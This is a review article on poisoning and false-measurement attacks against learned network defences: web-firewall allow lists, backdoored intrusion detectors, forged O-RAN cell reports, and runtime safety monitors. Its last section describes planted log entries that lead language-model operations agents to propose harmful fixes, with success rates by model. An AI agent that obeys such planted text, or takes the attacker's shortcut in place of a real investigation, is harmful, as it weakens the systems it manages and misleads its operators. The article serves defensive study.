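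Without poisoned training data, the list blocked all ten attacks. When 0.2% of the training requests were malicious, or about two, it let through 17% of the attacks on average. At 0.5%, or about five, it let through half, and at 1% it let through all of them. A character could get onto the list however rarely it appeared in the traffic, so each new malicious request could add more characters.

The researchers call the list "degraded" at 0.2% and "broken" at 0.5%. These labels come from a failure score that combines two rates:

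F = 2ec/(e + c)

Here e is the evasion rate, the share of attacks that the list lets through, and c is the contamination rate, the share of learned rules that accept at least one attack. A list is degraded when F exceeds 0.10 and broken when it exceeds 0.40. If a list has only one rule, c is 1 if that rule accepts any attack, so F is 0.29 when e is 17% and 0.67 when e is 50%.

All 15 ordinary usernames in the test still passed, so legitimate users would have noticed nothing. Operators therefore can't rely on user complaints to detect this kind of poisoning.

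The list let through three in ten attacks on a second field, for free-text comments, even when it had learned only from clean traffic. Legitimate comments contain much of the same punctuation as attacks.

### What an attacker has to send

Suppose a firewall learns from one day of traffic with 10,000 honest sessions and permits any request pattern that appears in at least 0.5% of sessions. No honest user sends the pattern that the attacker wants permitted. If the attacker adds *a* sessions containing it, the pattern's share is *a*/(10,000 + *a*), which first reaches 0.5% when *a* is 51. The table compares this rule with three stricter ones.

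| Rule for accepting a pattern | Sessions the attacker needs | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| In 0.5% of all sessions | 51 | Nothing |
| The same, from at least 50 addresses over at least 12 hours | 51 | 50 addresses and half a day |
| In 0.5% of sessions from trusted addresses, which send 2,000 of the 10,000 | 11 | Control of a trusted address |
| In 90% of all sessions | 90,000 | Nothing |

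Requiring many addresses forces the attacker to spread the sessions out, which is easy for someone who controls a network of hijacked computers, but it doesn't increase the number of sessions needed. Counting only trusted addresses reduces that number, because there is less honest traffic to outweigh, so this defense works only if attackers are kept off those addresses. The 90% rule makes the attacker send nine times as much traffic as all the honest users together.

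Commercial firewalls have used similar rules for years. Imperva's 2014 technical brief *Dynamic Profiling* says that, by default, the firewall learns most new elements only after they appear from 50 addresses or users and in 12 different hours. F5's current manual *Changing How a Security Policy is Built* says that one session from a trusted address is enough by default to change the policy or prompt a suggestion, while untrusted addresses must supply more. It warns that trusting every address, an option meant for test environments, could compromise the policy.

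### How much trust filtering restores

*WAPP* tested seven trust signals on a synthetic set of 1,080 clean and 116 malicious requests. Some signals remove individual requests, such as those the existing firewall flagged or the website answered with an error. Others stop the system from writing a rule for a page until it has seen at least 50 requests, or requests from at least 50 addresses. A frequency floor permits a punctuation mark in a field only if at least 90% of the recorded values contain it. None of the signals requires traffic that the operator knows to be clean.

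In the table, resilience is 1 minus the failure score.

| Filtering | Contamination rate | Evasion rate | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 35% | 53% |
| Number of addresses only | 67% | 32% | 57% |
| Firewall flags only, with a ban on repeat offenders | 55% | 18% | 73% |
| Frequency floor only | 27% | 24% | 74% |
| All seven signals | 11% | 9% | 90% |
| Kruegel and Vigna's method from 2003 | 55% | 29% | 62% |

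Most of the improvement came from the frequency floor and the firewall flags. Counting addresses added little, as the example above suggests. The floor was the only signal whose removal from the full set lowered resilience, from 90% to 77%. The flags help only against attacks that the existing firewall recognises.

The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew the rules and sent malicious requests from 60 addresses for more than 12 hours, which met the requirements on sources and time. But the character the attacker wanted to add never appeared in more than half of the recorded values, so the floor kept it off the list.

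### The cost to legitimate users

A floor that blocks the punctuation used in attacks also blocks the same punctuation in legitimate requests. When the researchers turned on the default defence for the username field, no attacks got through even with 10% malicious traffic, but the firewall blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. On the comment field, it blocked every legitimate comment in the test. In a separate check, it rejected "Great product, arrived on time!" because only 47% of the training comments had a comma and 20% an exclamation mark. In the experiment with all seven signals, the firewall blocked only 2% of legitimate requests, but the test requests included no free text with varied punctuation.

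Lowering the floor fixes this on clean traffic. In a test with 43 legitimate usernames, *WAPP* blocked 28 with the floor at 90%, 13 at 20% and none at 10%. The 10% floor still stopped all 13 genuine attacks, but it would make poisoning much easier. In the example with 10,000 honest sessions, the attacker would need 1,112 sessions instead of 90,000. The simulated attacker with 60 addresses, who reached a share of 50%, would have exceeded the floor.

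The researchers also used a language model to write the rules from the same clean traffic. It blocked none of 50 legitimate usernames, while the statistical method blocked 38. It blocked 13 of 50 legitimate comments, compared with 39 for the statistical method, but it let through two attacks in ten and the statistical method let through none. The researchers kept the statistical method as the default and suggest using the language model to advise an operator, who would approve each change.

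A frequency floor might let an attacker block legitimate users on purpose, though *WAPP* did not test this. Suppose the floor is 90% and 95% of the 10,000 honest sessions contain a hyphen in a product code. An attacker who sends 556 sessions without a hyphen pushes the share just below the floor, and the next version of the list rejects almost every honest user.

### A detector that learns from connection records

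Intrusion detectors classify network traffic as benign or as some type of attack. They read a summary of each connection, called a flow, with details such as its duration and the timing of its packets. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, point out that operators of software-defined networks often retrain such detectors and share data between networks, which creates more opportunities for poisoning. They trained a neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with over 80 measurements per flow, and did not experiment on a live network.

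They planted backdoors by altering one or two measurements in a tiny share of the training flows. The network learned to classify an attack as benign whenever the trigger was present. They report that backdoors were effective with 0.001% of the training data altered, or one flow in 100,000. The table gives their results before and after a repair for brute-force attacks, which try many passwords.

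| Share of training flows altered | Attacks let through | Attacks let through after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

This attack's backdoor was unreliable at a poisoning share of 0.001% and fully effective at 0.005%. Other triggers did better. Timing measurements worked at very low poisoning shares, and two packet-rate measurements that were weak separately worked almost every time together. When two measurements were altered, accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97%, so a standard test would not have revealed the backdoor.

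These shares are far smaller than those in *WAPP*, but the attacker also has more power. A visitor can choose when to send packets but usually can't edit training records or decide how the operator labels them. *PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) narrowed this gap and showed that correct labels are not enough to prevent a backdoor. Its attacker planted backdoors by contributing only genuinely benign traffic, which made up 1% or less of the training data.

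To diagnose a suspect detector, Spelter and colleagues change one measurement at a time in a sample of attack flows. They look for the smallest change that makes the detector call most of the flows benign, for example 80%. This test is not enough to identify a trigger, because clean detectors are also sensitive to some measurements. In one poisoned detector, the measurement the attacker had altered ranked only 21st.

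They therefore run the same search on a reference model, which they train to copy the detector's normal behaviour using a small set of trusted data. For each measurement, let d be the difference between the two models in the smallest change needed, and a the difference in how many attacks get through. They divide each difference by the largest one found for any measurement, so both d and a run from 0 to 1, and calculate

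score = (d + a + √(d² + a²))/3.

When connection duration was the trigger, d was 1 and a was 0.88, which gives a score of 1.07. The next highest measurement scored 0.67. When the trigger was a timing total for packets in the return direction, it scored 0.89, but the highest score, 0.91, belonged to a measurement that nobody had altered. An engineer using this method should therefore examine several of the top measurements.

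The repair removes the artificial neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger, then briefly retrains the network on clean data. It worked well at every share in the table except 0.005%, where about a quarter of the triggered attacks still got through. Both the diagnosis and the repair require clean data, which an operator may not have if the detector has always learned from live traffic.

Spelter and colleagues measured attacks that the detector let through, but their only measure of harm to legitimate users was overall accuracy on clean traffic. That harm could be severe. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that stores old examples and learns from them again at each update, so that it doesn't forget earlier attacks. When they gave every stored example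 a wrong label, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%. Benign traffic made up 77% of the test flows, so the detector must have classified more than 99% of it as attacks.

If such a detector blocked traffic automatically, nearly every user would lose service, and the operator would soon notice. A backdoor in the same stored examples was much harder to notice, because overall accuracy stayed above 97% while almost all attacks with the trigger passed as benign. Both attacks require write access to those examples, so an ordinary visitor could not carry them out.

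### How long to wait before learning

A firewall that waits longer before updating sees more legitimate traffic and gives its operator more time to check what it has learned. But until it learns about a new page or field, it may block the people who use it. An intrusion detector has the opposite problem. Ariffin and colleagues note that new attacks go undetected while operators prepare the next version.

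Firewall makers leave much of this choice to the customer. F5's *Reference* recommends slow learning for sites that attackers are likely to target during the learning period, and fast learning for low-risk sites. F5 says that fast learning in an older version of the product could build the policy from a single address. F5's *Policy Builder*, for a newer product, describes a default seven-day waiting period before new elements can take effect. An engineer must deploy the changes even when the software has accepted them automatically.

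Other products can act much sooner. With NetScaler's *dynamic profiling*, the firewall alerts an administrator when it learns a new exception and applies the exception unless the administrator rejects it within a grace period. Customers set this period in minutes, and the manual's examples range from 7 to 30. If an attack arrives at night, the firewall could therefore start permitting such requests before anyone reads the alert, though customers can limit learning to a list of trusted clients.

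Waiting alone does little against a patient attacker. In *WAPP*, requiring activity over at least 12 hours raised resilience only from 53% to 57% when no other signal was on. The delay is more useful if the operator tests new rules during it. WAPP first loads each new rule in shadow mode, in which the firewall records what it would block without blocking it, and replays both legitimate requests and attacks. This can reveal faults that more data would not. One username rule scored a high 0.77 out of 1 for the amount of evidence behind it but still blocked 28 of 43 legitimate names.

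An operator also can't rely on an alarm for changes in traffic patterns to detect poisoned data. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of detectors for connected devices, such alarms showed no clear overlap with the examples that the experimenters had mislabelled. Legitimate traffic changes too, so an alarm is only a reason to inspect the new data before training on it, and the data may be poisoned even if there is no alarm.

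How long to wait before enforcing a rule also depends on the field. In a wider test of two practice websites, *WAPP* blocked no legitimate requests on fields with a narrow format, such as identification numbers, but blocked 33% to 47% of legitimate requests on text fields. An operator could enforce rules for the narrow fields soon after testing them, since a number field that has started to accept quotation marks is easy to spot. Text fields need a larger sample of real entries and a person to decide which punctuation to allow.

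## False measurements fed to models that steer mobile users

Even a traffic-steering model that, unlike a poisoned firewall, has learned the right rules can send a phone to the wrong cell, because it relies on measurements that other equipment reports. An attacker who falsifies those measurements doesn't need a trigger to activate a backdoor. In a shared mobile network, that attacker could be a competing operator.

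### A cell that overstates its own service

Mobile operators often share infrastructure. Vodafone and Orange share networks in rural and suburban Spain, and Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica share thousands of sites in Germany. When one company's cell serves another company's customer, the customer's operator may have to pay, so a cell that attracts more phones can earn its owner more. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called APATE, in which a cell exploits this arrangement by misreporting its KPIs.

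They tested it on a simulated network of six cells and 50 moving phones, with no real users or radio signals. The simulator sent KPIs to a working RIC built from the O-RAN Software Community's open-source code and carried out the RIC's handover commands.

Four xApps steer phones between cells. One stores the incoming KPIs in a database, and another picks out phones whose service looks abnormal. A third forecasts the service that neighbouring cells would provide to each of these phones. According to the O-RAN Software Community's *User’s Guide*, the fourth checks whether the forecast throughput is higher in a neighbouring cell, and orders a handover to that cell if the forecast exceeds a threshold set by the operator.

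Suppose the threshold is 10 megabits per second. A phone can expect 8 in its current cell and would get 6 in cell C. With accurate reports, the phone stays where it is. If false reports from C raise the forecast for that cell to 12, the xApp moves the phone to C, where it gets 6.

The attacker trains a copy of the forecasting model and uses it to find small changes to its own KPIs that raise the forecast. It then sends the altered KPIs to the RIC in its usual reports. Encryption and authentication don't stop the attack, because the reports come from a genuine cell.

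The table shows the average number of phones in each cell. In the first attack only BS5 reported false measurements, and in the second both BS1 and BS5 did. Each attack began from the same conditions as the run without an attack beside it.

| Cell | Honest run | BS5 lies | Second honest run | BS1 and BS5 lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS1 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| BS2 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| BS3 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
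| BS4 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| BS5 | 4.3 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| BS6 | 14.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 7.2 |

When only BS5 reported false measurements, it served about 2.5 times as many phones as in the run with no false reports. Aizikovich and colleagues describe this as a "248.5% greater" allocation, but 248.5% is the ratio of the two averages, so the increase is about 148%. Nearly all of the additional phones came from BS6. When two cells reported false measurements, BS6 lost half its phones, and those two cells together gained between 11 and 12 of the 50.

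These figures show a loss for the neighbouring operator but not how much users suffered. Aizikovich and colleagues say that the attack lowers users' quality of service, which is likely for a phone that moves to a worse cell, but they don't report measurements of throughput or dropped calls. BS6 was the most crowded cell in both honest runs, so the phones that stayed there may have had better service after the others left.

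The same attack could occur in a network with a single operator, if someone tampered with a base station before the operator bought it.

### A detector that compares each cell with the others

Aizikovich and colleagues also built a detector, MARRS, which could run as an xApp. For each cell, an autoencoder trained on normal data compresses the recent KPIs, including throughput, the number of phones and their signal quality. A second autoencoder reconstructs the original KPIs from this compressed data and an average of the other cells' compressed data. If the reconstruction differs too much from what the cell reported, MARRS marks the report as untrusted.

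An autoencoder given only one cell's KPIs was right 91.7% of the time, and adding the other cells' data raised this to 96.6%. The full two-stage design reached 99.2%. It detected every false report in the test, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct.

Those figures imply that about 18% of the test reports were false and that about 1% of the genuine ones triggered an alarm. Attacks would probably be much rarer in practice. If one report in a thousand were false, about nine in ten alarms would be false at the same error rates. Aizikovich and colleagues eliminated false alarms in the test by judging several successive reports together, but this slows detection.

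An operator may also find it hard to set the alarm threshold as well as the researchers did. MARRS learns only from honest data, but they chose the threshold that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms, and finding it requires labelled examples of the attack. They also didn't test MARRS against a cell that chose its false reports both to evade detection and to mislead the forecast.

### Attackers with and without access to the model

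Earlier experiments gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) attacked an xApp that identifies radio interference from images of the signal. A malicious xApp changed the images in a database shared by applications on the RIC. On synthetic 5G signals, changes of at most 4% to each pixel reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to zero. The simulated base station then chose the wrong response, such as slowing its transmissions when it should have changed frequency, and network capacity fell.

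In 2024, Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues attacked a reinforcement-learning agent that divides radio capacity among users (*Unmasking Vulnerabilities*). They trained the agent on data from the Colosseum emulator and tested it in a simulated city with four base stations and 40 phones. False signal data reduced users' data rates by 22% to 40%, depending on the slice. The largest drop, from 0.05 to 0.03 megabits per second, was in the slice for services that need very short delays. The share of capacity allocations that succeeded fell from 82.6% to 22.3%. A simpler attack also reduced data rates but left that share almost unchanged, at 82.0%.

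A rival supplier's application would not normally have a copy of the model it attacks. Gajjar et al. therefore assumed that the attacker can't see the model or its training data and can't send it test inputs. Their malicious application only observes the model's inputs and outputs, then trains a copy on them. The application also needs permission to write to the shared data. In a talk about this work, Gajjar et al. said an attacker might get that permission through badly configured access rules or default passwords.

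The attacker must also act quickly, because an xApp decides within a second. Calculating a new change for each input took 1.4 or 4 seconds, depending on the copy, so the attack missed 64.5% or 87.5% of the inputs. Gajjar et al. instead calculated in advance a single change that works on most inputs and that the attacker can add instantly.

Researchers tested a prepared change to the input of an interference classifier, using a laboratory network with real radio signals, a phone and a jammer. At the largest size tested, the change reduced the classifier's accuracy to 37%, worse than guessing between its two answers. At a fifth of that size, accuracy stayed at almost 99%. An attacker without access to the model may therefore have to make changes large enough for a simple check to detect.

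An attack on a slower application could harm many users at once. Gajjar et al. attacked an rApp that saves power by switching off extra cells when demand is low. They trained and tested the rApp on 40 days of load data from a real city network. With the best copy of the model, the attack made the rApp choose the attacker's preferred action in 69% of attempts and some wrong action in 90%. With full access to the model, these rates were 79% and 95%.

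In a separate emulation, the attack switched off two of six such cells at the busiest time. The phones they served moved to the cell that covers the whole area and overloaded it, and throughput fell sharply. Training the models on examples of the attack made them harder to mislead, but larger changes still misled them.

### How well detectors find forged values

In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that doesn't depend on which model the attacker wants to mislead. They ran an emulated network of three base stations and 50 phones for three hours, recording each phone's throughput, capacity use and packet counts every second. Their attacker either forges messages on the E2 link or controls a base station.

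The false values were drawn from the statistical distribution of a phone's real measurements, with its average and spread multiplied by 1.2 to 1.5. A neural network trained to tell false values from real ones detected between 62% and 99% of the false ones, doing best when the changes were large and the sequences of reports were long. Smaller changes also led to more false alarms.

Longer sequences take time to collect. A later paper, *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025), turns the detector into an xApp that operators could install, and notes that KPI reports usually arrive once a second. Ten reports would therefore take about ten seconds to collect, and a steering xApp could move the phone several times in that period. The calculation itself takes 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many xApps but too slow for those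 that must act within 10 milliseconds.

Alimohammadi and colleagues rated the potential harm as high for traffic steering and power saving, where false KPIs could cause many bad handovers or switch off cells that people need. They based these ratings on what each application controls and did not measure the harm.

### When the measurements are true

An attacker with enough phones in one cell may not need to forge measurements, because the phones can create real traffic and the cell will correctly report that it is busy. A detector for false values will not detect this because the measurements are accurate, but the network still reacts to the attacker's traffic. *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, a survey of O-RAN data, reports a proposal to assess the phones themselves, with one xApp that rates the risk from each phone and another that looks for misbehaviour.

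*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines how far a safety system can contain such attacks. Runtime assurance pairs a learned controller with a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified. A monitor hands control to the fallback when the network approaches an unsafe state, such as an overloaded cell. The learned controller can then be poisoned or wrong without causing an overload, if the monitor has accurate data on the network's state and the fallback can recover from that state.

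In a simulation, the system coped with an attacker who added 2 real sessions per period to one cell, but failed when the attacker added 5. The monitor still switched to the fallback at the right time, but the fallback couldn't handle the load. An operator can address this by adding capacity or limiting how much traffic a group of phones may send. False measurements are a separate problem because, unlike real traffic, they can stop the monitor from switching at all.

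### How many false channels a monitor can tolerate

Al-Eryani models the cells' loads with two equations, given here without measurement noise:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + aₖ

At step k, x lists how far each cell's load is from its target, u is the controller's action and w is a small disturbance. The matrix A describes how load persists and spills over to neighbouring cells, and B describes the effect of the controller's actions. The monitor receives only the readings y. The matrix C determines which loads each channel measures, and a is what the attacker adds to the readings from the channels they control.

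A system is observable if its state x can be worked out from the history of its sensor readings. Earlier work in control theory defines a system as k-sparse observable if it remains observable after any k sensors are removed. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that, without noise, a system's exact state can be recovered despite q corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

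Al-Eryani's theorem applies this condition to safety. It makes these assumptions:

- The equations describe the network exactly, the readings have no noise and the monitor reacts without delay.
- The attacker controls the same q channels throughout, or fewer, and can put any values on them. The attacker can also influence the learned controller.
- If the readings would fail to reveal some change in the loads, the learned controller is able to cause that change.
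- The fallback can keep the network safe if it takes over as soon as the loads leave a set range, called the trigger set.

Under these assumptions, a monitor that switches to the fallback only after the loads leave the trigger set can guarantee safety if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

The condition involves 2q channels, twice as many as the attacker controls. If a system isn't 2q-sparse observable, some change in the loads shows up on at most 2q channels. The attacker hides the change on half of them. The change still appears on the other half, which could mean that the loads have changed or that someone has falsified those channels. Both explanations involve at most q false channels, so the monitor can't distinguish between them, even though only one is dangerous.

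### An example with a few channels

Suppose a cell is overloaded when its load exceeds 90% of capacity. Its true load is steady at 95%, and the attacker wants the monitor to estimate it at 60%. Every channel measures the load directly. The monitor is given the number of channels the attacker might control, but not which ones.

| Channels | Controlled by the attacker | Readings | Loads that fit the readings |
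|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 60, 95 | 60 or 95 |
| 3 | 1 | 60, 95, 95 | 95 |
| 3 | 2 | 60, 60, 95 | 60 or 95 |
| 3 | 3 | 60, 60, 60 | Any |
| 5 | 2 | 60, 60, 95, 95, 95 | 95 |

If one of three channels gives a false reading, the monitor can rule out a load of 60%, because that load would require two false readings. In general, the monitor needs more than 2q channels to handle q false readings. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) states the same limit for larger systems, where nobody can reliably reconstruct the state once an attacker controls half or more of the sensors.

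An honest majority may not be enough when the channels measure different things. Suppose cells A and B have equal capacity and loads of 95% and 25%. One channel measures A, one measures B and one measures their total, 120% of one cell's capacity. The attacker changes A's reading to 60%, so the monitor receives 60%, 25% and 120%. The first two don't add up to the third, so at least one reading must be false. If A's is false, A is at 95% and overloaded. If B's is false, both cells are at 60% and safe. Two of the three readings are honest, but the monitor can't determine whether A is overloaded. This agrees with the theorem, because removing the readings for A and B leaves only the total, which doesn't determine the two loads.

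A second, independent reading of A solves the problem. The monitor now receives 60, 95, 25 and 120, and if only one of these readings is false, A must be at 95%. One false reading could still hide an overload in B, but that doesn't matter if the operator needs to protect only A. Al-Eryani also proves this more general version, in which the readings need to determine only the loads that define safety.

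### Why detection can reach 99% and still be impossible

In the original example with three channels, suppose the attacker controls the readings for A and B and reports 60 for each. The monitor receives 60, 60 and 120. The sum is correct, every value is ordinary, and the readings are identical to those of a safe network. No detector that uses only these channels can detect the attack, however much data it was trained on.

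Al-Eryani's proof shows that below the threshold, a monitor with q false channels can't determine whether the network is safe. The monitor may still detect that the readings conflict, as with 60, 25 and 120, and raise an alarm. The result is therefore slightly weaker than Al-Eryani's conclusion that no detector can separate an attack from benign operation. The attack becomes undetectable when the attacker controls every channel on which the change would appear, which may take up to 2q channels.

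The detection rates of 62% to 99% are for false values that Alimohammadi and colleagues drew at random from an inflated pattern, so the values tended to look unlike the phone's normal behaviour. The theorem instead concerns an attacker who knows how the network behaves and chooses values that fit together. A detector can find nearly all the random forgeries and still miss one made by this attacker on the same network. More training data may improve its results on random forgeries, but if the channels can't be used to tell a safe state from a dangerous one, only a new measurement will help.

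Not every attacker could choose such values. In Al-Eryani's simulations, the attack left detectable traces in 92% of trials when the attacker's model of the network was wrong by 1%, and in 76% when it was wrong by 0.5%. An ordinary detector may therefore catch an attacker who knows the network only roughly.

A monitor that can't determine which explanation is true can also keep the network safe by switching to the fallback if any possible explanation is dangerous. In one simulated attack, a monitor that followed this rule switched at step 13, and the load peaked at 58% of the overload limit. A monitor that accepted whichever explanation the attacker preferred never switched, and the load passed the limit at step 16. Even a monitor that used a standard method to find the best overall fit to the readings switched in time, at step 14, and the load peaked at 77% of the limit.

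This caution lets the attacker force the network onto its fallback controller at will. Users would avoid an overload but lose whatever improvement the learned controller provides, possibly for as long as the attack continues.

### Measurements that the attacker cannot write

A few measurements that phones can't falsify may be the most useful addition to a network that already relies on phones' reports. Base stations measure how much capacity they use and count the connections they accept. A phone can raise these numbers by sending real traffic, but it can't forge them.

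Al-Eryani's main example has six cells in a ring, with six channels based on phones' reports and two trusted counters. This system can tolerate one false channel. With a third trusted counter, it could tolerate all six phone-based channels being false, because the three counters alone are enough to work out every cell's load. The counters' positions also matter. In one comparison, the system tolerated two false channels when its two counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when they were far apart. That result applies to this ring, so an operator would have to repeat the calculation for its own network.

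The calculation can be wrong if the model of the network is inaccurate. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from recorded data, an error of about 0.14% raised the apparent tolerance from one false channel to three. The extra tolerance depended on differences too small to distinguish from ordinary noise. Requiring the differences to exceed a minimum size restored the correct answer.

Counters inside the base station wouldn't stop APATE, because the lying operator owns the base station, a case the theorem excludes. The measurement would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from a customer's home operator, which could compare the forecast throughput with the data its own core network delivers to the phone after a handover. Operators of wide-area networks cross-check the counters on neighbouring routers in much the same way. A cell that repeatedly delivered 6 megabits per second after a forecast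 of 12 would stand out, though only after some customers had already moved to it.

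## Language-model operations agents misled by planted log entries

A monitor can sometimes check a false KPI against other numbers. Operations agents also read text, such as software error messages, and anyone who can cause an error can often choose some of that text. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether an outsider could use such text to make an agent harm the system it manages. (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations.) The agents proposed the attacker's harmful fix in 90% of 180 trials. The targets were three test web services with no real users, and the trials did not include routers or base stations.

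### From an alert to a remedy

An operations agent works from telemetry, the measurements, counters and logs that a service reports about itself. It usually starts when monitoring software raises an alert, for example because errors per minute have exceeded a set limit. The agent requests logs and measurements, uses them to decide where to look next, and continues until it settles on a cause. It then proposes a remedy. An engineer may carry it out, or a second agent may do so through a command line without waiting for human approval.

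In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, Pasquini and colleagues show part of an ordinary run. The alert reported many requests for pages that the server could not find. The agent listed the running programs, read the web server's logs, traced some requests between programs and checked the firewall rules. It concluded that a wrong setting was preventing one program from connecting, and recommended correcting the port. The experimenters had indeed introduced a faulty setting.

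### How a stranger's words get into the logs

When a visitor requests a page that doesn't exist, the web server records the requested address. Applications also record the unknown names that people use in failed logins. Engineers need these details to investigate failed requests. But the sender chooses them, and a name field may accept several sentences. An attacker can therefore put text in the log without a password or direct access to it. In one attack on a social-network application, 120 requests left 29 telemetry entries containing the attacker's text.

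The failed requests can also prompt the agent to investigate. In the main trials, more than 100 errors within a minute triggered an alert, and the attacker's requests were enough to trigger it. While investigating the errors, the agent read the attacker's explanation of them in the logs.

The planted log entry gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and a matching remedy that would leave the system open to a later break-in. The agent's task is to find a cause and a remedy, and taking both from the entry requires less work than a real investigation. Pasquini and colleagues compare the result to reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the intended work, although in this case the attacker provides the shortcut.

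These attacks are a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides text for a language model in material the model will read. In the best-known versions, the attacker tells the model to ignore its instructions. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten of these on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to mislead, and none worked. The agent recognised an attack in 54% of the runs and ignored the text in another 43%.

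### The 180 trials

The three applications are a social network made of more than twenty cooperating programs, an online shop and a hotel-booking service, all from AIOpsLab, a public test suite for operations agents. Pasquini and colleagues used two agent designs, each with two OpenAI models, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to apply one of three remedies: installing software from an untrusted source, returning a program to an old version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent design, model and remedy five times.

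| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful remedy | Old version 93%, untrusted source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The hotel service was hardest to attack because the attacker's text reached only its records of requested web addresses, where standard URL encoding garbled it. The shop produced so much other telemetry that the agent sometimes never read the planted entries. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the downgrade succeeded most often because it looks most like a normal repair, but it led the other two remedies by about three runs in 60. The difference between the models is more convincing, at about ten runs in 90.

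The attack also worked without an alert. When the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 inspected the applications on a schedule, it proposed the attacker's remedy in 11 of 15 runs.

A trial counted as a success if another language model judged that the agent's remedy matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 runs by hand and found no mistakes in that model's judgments. Their breakdown lists 20 failures, but the published rates imply 18, so the true average success rate may be 89%.

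The applications also had no fault of their own during these trials. The only problem was the burst of errors, which the attacker caused. In a real outage, an agent would have evidence of a genuine fault to weigh against the planted explanation, and the trials do not show how often it would still accept that explanation.

Three existing prompt-injection detectors gave little protection when Pasquini and colleagues ran them on every line the agent received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the planted text, and the academic tool DataSentinel detected 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean text.

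### How much depends on the model

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are well behind the models an operator could choose in late 2026. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, most of them newer than these two. Each model read 32 different planted entries, in cloud-service logs and similar records, five times per entry. The models could issue commands, but the test software intercepted them instead of running them. The table shows how often a model's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one.

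| Model | Told that it can investigate and fix problems | Told to report and not to fix anything |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o did better here than in the AIOpsLab trials, but Shah's measure is stricter because it requires an exact copy of the command. The choice of model makes a large difference. Instructing the model only to report also helps, although with Llama this still failed in nearly a third of trials.

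A model can recognise planted text and still issue dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the text in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19% of trials. It issued none after reading harmless logs, so the planted text probably had some effect. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs (18%) as with planted entries (16%), but with planted entries more than half of those commands exactly matched the attacker's. Shah identified dangerous commands using an unvalidated list of text patterns, so the dangerous-command rates are rough.

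Commercial filters did no better than in the earlier trials. Microsoft's detected one of the 32 entries and Google's detected none. Amazon's doesn't inspect the results that tools return to a model, so it never examined the entries.

### What would carry over to network equipment

The attack on web services needs an operations agent, an interface open to the public, and telemetry that records input to that interface. Parts of a mobile or internet network would meet the last two conditions. Customer portals record failed logins, firewalls may record the web addresses users request, and name servers may record the domain names users look up.

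A core router is a harder target. It forwards packets without recording the text inside them, it reports mostly numeric counters, and operators normally keep its management interface off the public internet. An attacker would need another way to reach the agent, such as a comment on a support ticket or a log from a server they had already broken into.

The harmful remedies on routers would also differ from those on servers. Router software usually comes from the manufacturer as a signed package, so an agent could not simply add an untrusted software source as it can on an ordinary server. It might still install an older version, weaken a setting, withdraw a route or open a firewall. A bad change to a router can also cut the connection that engineers need to reverse it.

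*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on network tasks in 80 attack scenarios, with text planted in material such as switch logs, firewall logs, routing alerts, support tickets or staff chat. In each scenario, a model chose one action from a short list that included reading logs, opening a ticket and changing a device's configuration. Three small models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 trials, mostly an unapproved configuration change.

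The tools were simulated, so no equipment changed. The scenarios also begin with the planted text already in place and therefore do not show whether an outsider could get it into a switch's log. Plausible text, such as a false claim that a manager had approved the change, succeeded in 97.5% of trials. Crude orders to ignore policy succeeded in 67.5%, but had failed completely against GPT-4o. This suggests that the models' small size, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, accounts for part of the high rate.

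### Replacing what users wrote

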